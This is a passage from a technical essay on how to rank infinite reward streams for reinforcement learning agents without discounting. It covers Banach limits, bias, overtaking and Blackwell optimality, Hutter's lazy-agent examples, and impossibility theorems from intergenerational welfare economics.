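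The average for a single trip is misleading here. The expected long-run average is 0 on the direct route and 4 points a step on the safe one, so the safe route is better whether we take the expectation or the limit first. The direct route satisfies the asymptotic definition of ergodicity, because its time average and ensemble average both converge to 0.

Even with bounded rewards, the long-run time average can differ from the ensemble average if runs end up in different parts of the environment. Suppose a single coin toss decides between a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 0 at every step. The time average is 1 or 0, while the ensemble average is always 1/2. The gamble is worth 1/2 whether we take the expectation or the limit first, so it ranks above a steady 0.4. Someone who prefers the steady 0.4 is objecting to the risk, and changing how we take limits won't address that. Ryabko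 and Hutter leave the gamble's value undefined because they require the average to be the same in almost every run.

Baumann and colleagues give a more practical version, in which the delivery robot may be in a small town or a big city with different risks. A policy chosen for the average of the two may be wrong in both, so they recommend that the robot learn a policy for the place it is in. AIXI's mixture has this structure by design. It behaves as if one environment were drawn at the start, and different environments lead to different long-run averages, so a criterion that required ergodicity could not apply to it.

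### The reply from expected utility theory

The betting game comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Its proponents hold that economists have wrongly relied on averages over possible outcomes when what matters to a person is growth over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), a person's utility function reflects how their wealth changes over time. If wealth grows by multiplication, as in the betting game, the appropriate utility is the logarithm of wealth, because maximizing its expected change also maximizes growth in a single long run.

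Several economists have replied that this misunderstands expected utility theory, which assigns a number to each possible outcome and ranks choices by the expected value of that number. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that the theory assumes nothing about processes over time, including whether they are ergodic, and that it applies equally well to a choice someone makes only once.

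They also give an example in which the growth rate is a poor guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, so it always leaves less than a cent. In each round of process B, wealth is multiplied by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divided by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 0.999, yet A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is so large. This is a convincing objection to using the growth rate over three rounds. It is weaker for an endless process, in which the loss is certain to happen eventually.

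Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximization with expected utility on a standard problem, how to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one. Maximizing growth puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset, where μ is its expected return, σ its volatility and r the safe return. For a common family of utility functions, maximizing expected utility gives the same formula divided by the investor's coefficient of risk aversion. With μ − r = 5% and σ = 20%, maximizing growth puts 125% into the risky asset, which means borrowing to invest, whereas an investor with a coefficient of 3 would choose about 42%. The answers are the same only when the coefficient is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Matthew Ford and John Kay criticize ergodicity economics more broadly in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under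 Uncertainty*, describing it as traditional growth optimization with "a new metaphysical justification".

In reinforcement learning, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Majeed's order has the form of expected utility, with the return of a run as its utility. In the betting game, we could define the return as the run's average growth in log wealth. An agent that maximized the expected value of this return would stake a quarter of its wealth each time, as the ergodicity economists would advise. The dispute is about which number to assign to each run, and neither side provides one for a run whose average never converges.

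### Banach limits

There are functions that attach an average to every bounded stream and avoid the mixture problem of the lower average. A Banach limit, named after the mathematician Stefan Banach, assigns a number to each bounded sequence in such a way that:

- The value of a weighted sum of two sequences is the weighted sum of their values.
- Dropping the first term of a sequence does not change its value.
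- The sequence 1, 1, 1, … has the value 1.
- A sequence with no negative terms does not have a negative value.

*Vector-Valued Banach Limits and Vector-Valued Almost Convergence* (2018) explains that a Banach limit always lies between the limit inferior and the limit superior of the sequence, so it equals the ordinary limit when there is one.

These rules determine the value of some sequences that have no limit. Dropping the first term of 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which must have the same value. The two sequences add up to 1, 1, 1, …, so each has the value 1/2 under every Banach limit.

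Other sequences get different values from different Banach limits. *Banach limits* (2019) cites a theorem of Sucheston's that the values for any one sequence fill an interval, whose ends depend on the lowest and highest averages over long windows starting anywhere in the sequence. The doubling-run stream contains windows of any length that are all 0s and others that are all 1s, so different Banach limits give it every value from 0 to 1. The same is true of the stream with runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, even though its limit average is 1/2. According to a theorem of Lorentz's in *Rainwater-Simons-type convergence theorems for generalized convergence methods* (2010), all Banach limits agree on a sequence only if its window averages converge at the same rate wherever the windows begin.

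A Banach limit of the rewards can therefore differ from the limit average. Some Banach limits give a sequence and its running averages the same value, but *Decomposition of the set of Banach limits into discrete and continuous subsets* (2024) notes that not all do. A simple remedy is to apply the Banach limit to the running averages instead. The result equals the limit average whenever that exists, and otherwise lies between the lower and upper averages.

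This solves the mixture problem in the coin-flip example. A Banach limit that gives the doubling-run stream 0.6 must give its mirror image 0.4, because the two streams add up to 1 at every step. The coin flip is then worth 1/2 whether we take the expectation before or after the limit. Learning which stream it has may raise or lower the agent's estimate, but the average of the possible new estimates is still 1/2.

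The difficulty is specifying a Banach limit. The usual existence proof relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which does not construct one. *Integration on the Surreals* (2022) shows that this is unavoidable. Without the full axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that Banach limits exist, even if the weaker principle of dependent choice is added. These axioms are enough for most of ordinary analysis, so nobody can write down a formula and prove by ordinary means that it defines a Banach limit. An earlier version, *Integration on the Surreals* (2015), also notes that if Banach limits exist, so does a set of real numbers without the "Baire property", a form of regularity shared by every set built by the usual explicit methods.

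In random environments, an arbitrary Banach limit may not be enough, because the return can be such an irregular function of the run that its expectation is undefined. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (2013) describes medial limits, which are Banach limits for which the expectation of the limit is defined and equals the limit of the expectations. Their existence does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory, even with the full axiom of choice. It does follow if we add the continuum hypothesis, or a weaker assumption given in *The Filter Dichotomy and medial limits* (2010).

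Even if we accept those assumptions, we still have to choose among many Banach limits. Depending on the choice, applying one to the running averages can give the doubling-run stream any value from 1/3 to 2/3, so some Banach limits place it above a steady 0.4 and others place it below. The choice is as arbitrary as that of a discount factor, and unlike a discount factor, a Banach limit can't be written down explicitly. Every Banach limit also ignores anything that happens in a finite number of steps, as the limit average does.

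We could avoid choosing a Banach limit by ranking one stream at least as high as another only when every Banach limit gives its running averages at least as high a value. By Sucheston's theorem, this holds exactly when the difference between the two streams has a lower average of at least 0. This condition can be stated simply, without Banach limits, but it leaves many pairs of streams unranked. For example, the average difference between the doubling-run stream and a steady 0.4 swings between about −0.07 and 0.27, so neither ranks above the other.

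## Agents that postpone reward for ever, and the finer criteria meant to stop them

The limit average does not depend on the rewards in any finite stretch of time, so a policy that earns nothing for its first million steps and 1 per step afterwards ties with one that earns 1 per step from the start. As a result, an agent can postpone reward forever. Suppose that pressing a button brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and that waiting brings nothing. Pressing has a limit average of 1 whether the agent does it at step 1 or step 1,000, so at every step it is also optimal to wait once more and press later. Never pressing has a limit average of 0, but an agent that takes any optimal action at each step, with no rule for breaking ties, may still never press.

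### Immortal agents are lazy

In this example the agent is indifferent between waiting and not waiting, but Hutter found environments in which waiting looks strictly better. His parameter-free infinite-horizon agent, mentioned in the introduction, chooses its action at a given step by considering what the best policy for each lifetime m would do there. If that action stops changing as m grows, the agent takes it.

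One of these environments is the earlier "wait or take" example, which gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k for taking at step k. With a lifetime of m steps, the best policy waits until the last step and gets (m − 1)/m, which is 0.9 for m = 10 and 0.999 for m = 1,000. At step k, the best policy waits if m > k, so the infinite-horizon agent always waits and, as Hutter points out, gets nothing. Taking the limit differently would not produce an optimal policy, because none exists for total reward here. Under the limit average, every policy scores 0, because a single reward averages out to 0 over infinitely many steps.

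Hutter gives another example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". A day of work gives a reward of 0, a day of holiday gives 1, and s consecutive days of work entitle the agent to s² days of holiday. One long stretch of work gives a higher average reward than several short ones. Repeating two days of work and four of holiday gives an average of 2/3, while 100 days of work followed by 10,000 of holiday give 0.99. The best plan for a lifetime of m days is therefore to work for the first s days and rest for the other s², where s + s² = m. For example, s is 10 when m is 110, and 100 when m is 10,100.

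On day 10, the best plan is to work if m is at least 110. The same is true of any other day once m is large enough, so the infinite-horizon agent never takes a holiday. Hutter calls this "obviously the worst possible behavior". He expects AIXI to do the same once it has learned the rule, but he doesn't blame AIXI, since an agent that knew the environment from the start would fail too.

The limit average gives a sensible answer in this environment. Consider a policy that works 1 day and rests 1, works 2 and rests 4, works 3 and rests 9, and so on:

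| Rounds completed | Days so far | Days of holiday | Running average | Average after the next stretch of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 440 | 385 | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| 100 | 343,400 | 338,350 | 0.9853 | 0.9850 |
| 1,000 | 334,334,000 | 333,833,500 | 0.99850 | 0.99850 |

After N rounds, the agent has worked N(N + 1)/2 days and rested N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6, so the running average is (2N + 1)/(2N + 4), which tends to 1. The average is lowest at the end of each stretch of work, and these low points also tend to 1. The policy therefore has a limit average of 1, the highest possible, while working every day has a limit average of 0.

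The problem comes from taking the limit of the finite-horizon plans. Their average reward approaches 1 as m grows, but the policy they approach earns nothing. An agent that maximizes the limit average does not have to follow that policy, but it does give up some reward. After 10,100 days, the policy in the table has had 9,604 days of holiday, against 10,000 under the best plan for that lifetime. The shortfall keeps growing, but it does not affect the limit average because it becomes a negligible share of the total.

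Hutter attributes the problem to the environment being highly nonlocal in time, since work done now may pay off much later. He supposes that his infinite horizon would give correct behaviour in environments that meet a condition he calls weak separability, but he does not prove this.

In other environments the limit average itself has no optimal policy. Suppose "wait or take" is changed so that taking at step k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k at every later step, not just once. Taking at step k then has a limit average of (k − 1)/k, and never taking has a limit average of 0. Taking one step later is always better, but no policy reaches 1. An agent that only needs to come within 0.01 of 1 can take at step 100.

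This difficulty arises because taking is irrevocable. Suppose instead that the agent is at some level i and can either stay there for a reward of 1 − 1/i or climb to level i + 1 for no reward. If it stays at each level i for i steps before climbing, the share of its time spent climbing tends to 0, and its limit average is 1. A deterministic policy has to count its steps to achieve this, because one based on the current level alone either climbs for ever and earns 0 or stops at some level i and earns 1 − 1/i. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) gives an example with the same values, in which a history-dependent policy reaches 1 and no stationary deterministic policy does.

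### Criteria that register a finite delay

Several criteria refine the limit average so that finite delays count. A three-state MDP from *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* (Jonsson, 2017) is convenient for comparing them, with its rewards halved here to fit between 0 and 1. The agent chooses red or blue at the start, and its later actions don't affect the rewards. Red yields 1, 0, 1, 0, … and blue yields c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Both have a limit average of 1/2, whatever c is.

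The **bias** of a policy, also called its differential gain, is the total by which its rewards exceed its limit average. Red's rewards exceed 1/2 by 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, …, so the running total of the excess alternates between 1/2 and 0. When the running total keeps oscillating, the bias is its long-run average, here 1/4. Blue's running total alternates between c − 1/2 and c, so its bias is c − 1/4. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest limit average from every state and, among all policies that do, the highest bias. Red is therefore bias-optimal if c is less than 1/2, and blue is if c is more than 1/2.

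This fixes the problem with the button. Each step of waiting lowers the bias by 1, so pressing at once is the only optimal choice.

In more general environments, Hutter does not mind if the bias is infinite, because one can still rank infinite values against finite ones. He objects that the bias may not exist. For example, the stream with alternating runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, from the discussion of averages, has a limit average of 1/2, but its total excess swings ever more widely above and below zero. Averaging the running total does not produce a limit either, since the result keeps moving between about 0 and 1/4, so the stream has no bias.

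**Overtaking** compares the running totals of two policies. A policy is overtaking optimal if, from every state and against every other policy, its shortfall in expected total reward eventually stays below any given positive number. Red leads blue by 1 − c after an odd number of steps, and blue leads red by c after an even number. Unless c is 0 or 1, each is behind by a fixed amount infinitely often, so neither is overtaking optimal. Veinott's variant, **average overtaking**, uses the long-run average of the lead. Red's average lead is 1/2 − c, which equals the difference between the biases.

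Veinott also introduced a family of criteria, described by Dewanto and Gallagher, that use discounting with γ very close to 1. To compare two policies, let D(γ) be the first policy's discounted sum of rewards minus the second's, without the factor 1 − γ. The first policy is **n-discount optimal** if, from every state and against every other policy, the limit of D(γ)/(1 − γ)ⁿ as γ approaches 1 is at least zero. Here n can be −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on.

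For red against blue, D(γ) = 1/(1 + γ) − c. With n = −1, multiplying by 1 − γ gives a limit of 0, so the two policies tie, as they do under the limit average. With n = 0, the limit is 1/2 − c, the difference between the biases. If c = 1/2, this limit is also 0, and D(γ) simplifies to (1 − γ)/(2(1 + γ)). Dividing by 1 − γ then gives a limit of 1/4, so red wins at n = 1.

The pattern comes from expanding the discounted sum in a finite MDP. The sum equals the limit average divided by 1 − γ, plus the bias, plus further terms that vanish as γ approaches 1. Each time n increases by one, the criterion uses the next term to break any remaining ties.

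Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted case as a limit of the discounted case. A policy is **Blackwell optimal** if it is optimal for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1, so the criterion doesn't require choosing a particular γ. If c = 0.6, D(γ) is positive for γ below 2/3 and negative above it, so blue is Blackwell optimal. In the earlier choice between "left" and "right", right is Blackwell optimal for every N, because γᴺ exceeds one half once γ is close enough to 1.

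| Criterion | c = 0.4 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit average | tie | tie | tie |
| Overtaking | no optimal policy | no optimal policy | no optimal policy |
| Bias, average overtaking, 0-discount | red | tie | blue |
| 1-discount | red | red | blue |
| Blackwell | red | red | blue |

The middle column shows that Blackwell optimality still has a slight preference for earlier rewards. Red and blue have the same bias at c = 0.5, and red ranks higher only because its rewards come slightly sooner.

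### What implies what, and Blackwell's theorem

In a finite MDP, most of these criteria can be ordered by strength. Blackwell optimality implies n-discount optimality for every n, and n-discount optimality implies m-discount optimality for every m < n. Dewanto and Gallagher report Veinott's result that n-discount optimality is equivalent to Blackwell optimality when n equals the number of states, so larger values of n give no stronger criterion. At n = 0, n-discount optimality is equivalent to bias optimality and, as Lippman (1969) showed in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, to average overtaking. At n = −1, it is equivalent to having the highest limit average.

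Overtaking optimality implies average overtaking optimality, so it is a finer criterion than the bias. But it neither implies Blackwell optimality nor follows from it. In the red and blue example with c = 0.4, red is Blackwell optimal, but no policy is overtaking optimal. Now suppose an agent can receive a single reward of 1 at either step 1 or step 2. Both choices are overtaking optimal because their totals are equal from step 2 onwards, but only choosing the earlier reward is Blackwell optimal.

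Blackwell's theorem states that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, outline the usual proof. The discounted value of each stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such functions either coincide or cross only finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and at every γ one of them is optimal. Their order stops changing after the last crossing, so a policy that is best there stays best for every larger γ below 1.

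For finite MDPs, this theorem establishes most of the properties that the introduction tests for. An optimal policy exists, a plainly worse policy ranks lower, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan, because the same stationary policy is optimal from every state. The definition also has no arbitrary time scale.

Blackwell optimality also removes the need to choose a Banach limit arbitrarily for these problems. In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) describe a theorem of Neyman's about all linear valuations that lie between the lower and upper average, such as a Banach limit applied to the running averages. By this theorem, every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal under all of these valuations, and any Blackwell-optimal policy has this property.

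Flesch and colleagues show that an optimal policy may not exist if the valuation can lie outside those bounds. In their example, the agent chooses at every odd step between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at the next step. Half of the valuation's weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half lies entirely on the multiples of 4, entirely on the multiples of 8, and so on for every power of 2. If the agent takes the later reward only when it falls on a multiple of 2ⁿ, the value is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This value rises with n, but never taking the later reward gives only 1/2. No policy reaches the supremum of 1, for much the same reason as in "wait or take".

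Jonsson gives a further argument for the middle of the ladder. He considers rankings of reward streams that satisfy five conditions:

- More reward at some step, and no less at any other, is better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop at the same sufficiently late step, it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same reward in front of both streams leaves their ranking unchanged.
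- So does adding the same stream to both.

He proves that in a finite MDP, any policy that is optimal among stationary policies under such a ranking is also average overtaking optimal among them. People who accept the conditions can still disagree about ties or end up with no optimal policy, but they cannot prefer a policy with a lower bias. The limit average violates the first condition, and Blackwell optimality violates the second, which is why Blackwell optimality can separate red from blue at c = 0.5.

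### Finite MDPs with no overtaking-optimal policy

Overtaking is perhaps the most natural of these criteria, because it compares policies only by which is ahead in the long run. Jonsson calls it "overselective" because often no policy satisfies it. This happens even in the red and blue example, which has only three states and no randomness.

The problem does not depend on that example's strict alternation between two states. Brown, in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming*, studied which policies are best when a fixed number of steps remain. He found a finite MDP in which the only optimal policy alternates for ever between two rules, depending on whether the number of remaining steps is odd or even. Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, credit him with an MDP that has no overtaking-optimal policy even though it is aperiodic, meaning that it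 does not force the process through a fixed cycle. In Brown's example, one stationary policy still overtakes all the other stationary ones. Nowak and Vega-Amaya constructed an aperiodic MDP in which no stationary policy does so, even though the influence of the starting state fades exponentially fast.

A weaker definition requires only that no rival is strictly ahead at every late step. Red and blue both qualify if 0 < c < 1. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, prove that in every finite MDP without randomness, some stationary policy qualifies, as does every Blackwell-optimal policy. But the definition is rather permissive. In one of their examples, the agent can stay put for 0 per step or go round a loop that yields 1, −1, 1, −1, …. Staying put qualifies because the loop's total keeps returning to 0, whereas Blackwell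 optimality favours the loop because each gain comes before the loss.

With randomness, even the weaker definition can exclude every policy. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, found this in problems where the agent's only aim is to reach a target state, and one policy overtakes another if it is more likely to have arrived by every late step. They illustrate how comparisons can go back and forth with an agent that may try for the target with a success probability of 0, 1/2 or 7/8 at each step. If it always chooses 1/2, its chance of having arrived is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after one, two and three steps. Choosing 0, then 7/8, then 0 gives 0, 0.875 and 0.875. Repeating these two patterns, each policy is ahead infinitely often. (Always choosing 7/8 overtakes both, so this particular problem has a best policy. Their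 counterexample is more intricate.)

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also prove that such failures are in a sense exceptional. If one picks the transition probabilities at random, some stationary deterministic policy overtakes every other stationary policy. This is reassuring when modelling a particular system whose probabilities are known imprecisely, but less so when using AIXI, because its mixture includes the exceptional environments too.

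Hutter's holiday example has no overtaking-optimal policy either. One policy alternates between work and rest, working 1, 2, 3, … days and resting 1, 4, 9, … days. Merging its first two stretches of work gives a schedule that works 3 days and rests 9, which takes 12 days instead of 8, and then follows the original four days late. From day 8 onwards the new schedule is never behind. It pulls ahead each time the original starts work, by 3 days of holiday on day 11 and by 4 on day 24, and falls back to level when it works in turn. The same change improves any schedule with infinitely many stretches of work, and a schedule that stops working eventually runs out of holiday. The agent does not have to work for ever here, but it can always do better by postponing its early holidays a little longer.

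### Infinitely many states

Blackwell's proof relies on there being finitely many policies to compare and on value functions that cross only finitely often. In environments that depend on the whole history, every history counts as a separate state, so there are infinitely many states and both conditions can fail.

The original "wait or take", which gives only one reward, shows what happens with infinitely many policies. For each γ there is a best step at which to take, and it gets later as γ approaches 1, moving from step 5 for γ = 0.95 to step 32 for γ = 0.999 and step 317 for γ = 0.99999. No policy is optimal for every γ above some threshold, so none is Blackwell optimal. None is bias-optimal or overtaking optimal either, since waiting one more step always increases the total. The limit average ranks all policies equally in this environment, which removes the incentive to postpone. The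 finer criteria, which were meant to stop agents from postponing reward for ever, restore that incentive here.

Two policies are enough to break the other part of the proof. Suppose that the agent chooses at the start between a steady 1/2 per step and the doubling-run stream, with its runs of one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on. With the factor 1 − γ in front, the discounted return of the doubling-run stream is

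1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …

As γ approaches 1, this quantity keeps oscillating between about 0.497 and 0.503, crossing 1/2 infinitely often. Although the margin is tiny, each choice is better than the other for some γ arbitrarily close to 1, so neither is Blackwell optimal.

The values of two actions can also cross infinitely often with finitely many states if the MDP is robust, meaning that the agent plans for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a robust MDP where this happens as γ approaches 1, and shows that no policy is Blackwell optimal, even among those that use the whole history. Both actions have the highest average reward, so only the finer criterion, Blackwell optimality, has no optimal policy.

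The implications between the criteria can also fail when there are countably many states. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, showed that Veinott's averaged criterion and Blackwell's limiting one are then no longer equivalent, and that a policy optimal under either need not have the highest average reward. A refinement meant to choose among the policies that are best on average can therefore choose one that is not. Flynn also gives fairly weak conditions under which both criteria do imply the highest average. Pitera and Stettner note that, with countably many states, Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist unless the process mixes its states sufficiently.

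### Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy

Even in a finite MDP, the discount factor above which discounting gives the Blackwell-optimal answer may be very close to 1. In the red and blue example with c above 1/2, this threshold is 1/c − 1, which is about 0.67 for c = 0.6, 0.961 for c = 0.51 and 0.996 for c = 0.501. No discount factor below 1 is high enough for every c, so a useful bound on the threshold has to depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary.

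In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards are bounded integers and that transition probabilities share a common denominator. Their results cover two-player games where players move one at a time, with MDPs as the one-player case. Such bounds matter because methods for discounted problems can find a Blackwell-optimal policy if γ is above the threshold, but these methods have running times that grow with 1/(1 − γ).

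Earlier work had shown that 1/(1 − γ) may have to be about 2^(n/3) for a problem with n states, which is about a million for 60 states. Allamigeon and colleagues tighten the known upper and lower bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, where previous proofs had compared every pair. They also show that fewer rungs of Veinott's ladder are needed to guarantee Blackwell optimality. The number grows roughly with the square root of the number of states rather than with the number of states, though it also depends on the size of the rewards. It is not known whether any algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time.

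An agent that has to learn its environment faces another obstacle. The finer criteria depend on whether policies have exactly the same average reward, and no finite amount of noisy data can establish that they do. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, give an example with two policies. The first has an average reward of 2 and an advantage early on, and the second has an average of 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is even slightly positive, the second policy is better, but if θ is exactly 0, the early advantage makes the first policy the only bias-optimal one.

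They nevertheless give a learning algorithm, HOPE, whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for any criterion in the hierarchy up to Blackwell optimality. After t steps, it treats differences smaller than about t^(−1/4) as ties and uses the next criterion to break them. This tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.03 after a million. Because it shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the typical estimation error, the algorithm eventually detects every real difference and still treats true ties as ties.

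The learner usually cannot tell when it has succeeded. Boone and Tuynman prove that it can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee success with any chosen confidence only if the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, meaning that only one policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for average reward. The condition is the same whether the aim is the highest average, the highest bias or Blackwell optimality. Where the guarantee is possible, the finer criteria add nothing, because that one policy is optimal under all of them.

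An agent that acts for ever may not need a stopping point. But HOPE chooses its actions uniformly at random throughout, so it earns only what random play would while it identifies the best policy. HOPE also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which rules out traps.

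## What no ranking of infinite reward streams can do

Economists have studied the same problem without an agent. They compare possible futures as infinite streams in which each number is the well-being of one generation. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving less weight to later generations was "ethically indefensible", and much of the later work studies rankings that treat generations equally. Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that the mathematics is the same if the numbers are payoffs to one perfectly patient agent. The theorems from this work therefore apply to reward streams, and they cover every possible criterion.

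### Anonymity and Pareto

Anonymity is the condition that swapping the rewards of two time steps makes no difference to the ranking. A single reward of 1 is then worth the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, which is one exact meaning of "undiscounted". Repeated swaps can reorder any finite number of steps but not infinitely many, so anonymity does not require 1, 0, 1, 0, … to tie with 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

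The Pareto demand is that one stream must rank above another if it has more reward at some step and no less at any other. It is the stream version of the introduction's test about plainly worse policies. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of streams, with ties allowed.

If every stream had the same finite length, adding up the rewards would satisfy both demands and rank every pair. With infinite streams, it is hard to satisfy both demands and still rank every pair.

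### No return satisfies both demands

The first impossibility theorem comes from *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965). The survey *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) states it for streams of numbers between 0 and 1. No complete and transitive ranking of such streams satisfies anonymity, the Pareto demand and continuity, where two streams are close if their rewards differ only slightly at every step.

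Continuity can fail when streams are ranked by their running totals. For every positive ε, the total of 0, ε, ε, ε, … eventually overtakes that of 1, 0, 0, 0, …, so the first stream ranks higher. But as ε shrinks to zero, the first stream approaches 0, 0, 0, …, which ranks below 1, 0, 0, 0, ….

Giving up continuity, a technical condition, does not help if the criterion has to assign a real number to each stream. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) showed that no such function satisfies both anonymity and the Pareto demand, even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

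To see why, suppose W is such a function. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, say 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, and so on. For each real number z between 0 and 1, define a stream that gives 1 at step n if the nth fraction is below z, and 0 otherwise. For z = 0.6 the stream starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and for z = 0.7 it starts 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Now improve each stream by changing its first 0 to a 1. By the Pareto demand, W is higher for the improved stream than for the original, so there is a gap between the two values.

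The gaps for different z cannot overlap. If z is smaller than z′, the stream for z′ has infinitely many 1s that the stream for z lacks, because infinitely many fractions lie between z and z′. The improved stream for z has only one extra 1. If necessary, we can swap that 1 with a 0 at a step where the stream for z′ has one of its extra 1s, and anonymity ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of W. The stream for z′ is then at least as good at every step and better at infinitely many, so its value is higher than that of the improved stream for z. Each gap contains a fraction, and these fractions are all different because the gaps don't overlap. But there are more real numbers z than fractions, so W cannot exist.

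Any numerical return defined for all reward streams must either treat some time steps differently from others or ignore some improvements. This applies to Majeed's question because Majeed's returns are numbers.

An anonymous return can increase with some kinds of improvement, depending on which rewards are possible. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, consider improvements at all but finitely many steps, with no loss at the others. An anonymous real-valued function can increase with every such improvement if and only if the set of possible rewards contains no subset ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest element. A finite set of rewards meets this condition, but the interval from 0 to 1 does not. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) considers improvements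 on a set of steps whose share of elapsed time tends to 1. An anonymous return can increase with all of those only if there are finitely many possible rewards.

With finitely many possible rewards, the lower average detects even more improvements, rising whenever the share of improved steps eventually stays above some positive number. It may not rise if that share repeatedly reaches a high level but keeps falling back toward zero, as with the earlier stream whose runs last k! steps and whose lower average is 0. Dubey and Laguzzi cite a proof that no anonymous real-valued function can increase for every improvement of that kind, even with only two possible rewards. Every anonymous return therefore shares this fault of Majeed's "cheap trick" for some pair of streams.

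### A complete ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking can order streams without assigning each one a number. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that a complete ranking of this kind can satisfy both demands. In Zame's outline, the proof first ranks one stream above another if finitely many of the first stream's rewards can be reordered so that it is at least as good as the second at every step and better at some step. This leaves most pairs unranked. A general theorem then extends the partial ranking to a complete one, but it relies on the axiom of choice and gives no rule for deciding the remaining pairs.

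Zame shows that this reliance is unavoidable. The usual axioms of set theory, with dependent choice but not the full axiom of choice, can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it satisfies both demands. If rewards can be any number between 0 and 1, these results need only a weak Pareto demand, which applies when one stream is better at every step. Zame uses the full Pareto demand for rewards that are either 0 or 1.

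The reason is that no such ranking is measurable, meaning roughly that some natural questions about it have no well-defined probability. Suppose one were measurable, and we drew two streams by tossing a fair coin for every reward. By the Hewitt–Savage law, an event that depends on independent tosses of the same coin, and is unaffected by reordering finitely many of them, has probability 0 or 1. So the probability that the first stream ranks above the second is 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because the streams are interchangeable and the reverse would be equally likely, so they tie with probability 1. Some fixed stream must then tie with almost every random stream. Flipping the first reward of a random stream leaves it just as random, so the flipped version also ties with the fixed stream, and therefore with the unflipped version. But the two versions differ at exactly one step, so their tie violates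 the Pareto demand.

Zame also stated, mistakenly, that almost all pairs tie in every ranking of this kind, measurable or not. In a correction to the paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some ranking satisfies both demands with almost no ties. The other theorems are unaffected, since their proofs use the faulty step only for measurable rankings, where it is valid.

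*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, working paper 2009, journal version 2010) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It assumes rewards of 0 and 1, completeness, anonymity and an intermediate Pareto condition, which requires a strict preference only if a stream is better at infinitely many steps. For rewards of 0 and 1, this result is stronger than Zame's because it assumes less.

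In the proof, each infinite set of time steps defines two mirror-image streams, which switch between runs of 1s and runs of 0s at those steps. The set 1, 2, 4, 8, … gives the doubling-run stream and its mirror image. The question for each set is whether the stream that starts with 0s ranks strictly above the one that starts with 1s. Lauwers shows that deleting suitable switching points always changes the answer. If the answer is yes, deleting the first point is enough, because the two streams then exchange roles apart from one finite run. No infinite set therefore gives the same answer for all its infinite subsets. This means that the sets with the answer yes form a non-Ramsey set, and proving that a non-Ramsey set exists also takes more than dependent choice.

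### What the known criteria give up

Lauwers concludes in the survey that an explicit criterion can have at most two of completeness, anonymity and the Pareto demand. The criteria from earlier sections fit this pattern:

| Criterion | Anonymous | Paretian | Complete | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounting | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower average | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | no | yes |
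| Blackwell | no | yes | no | yes |
| Svensson's ranking | yes | yes | yes | no |

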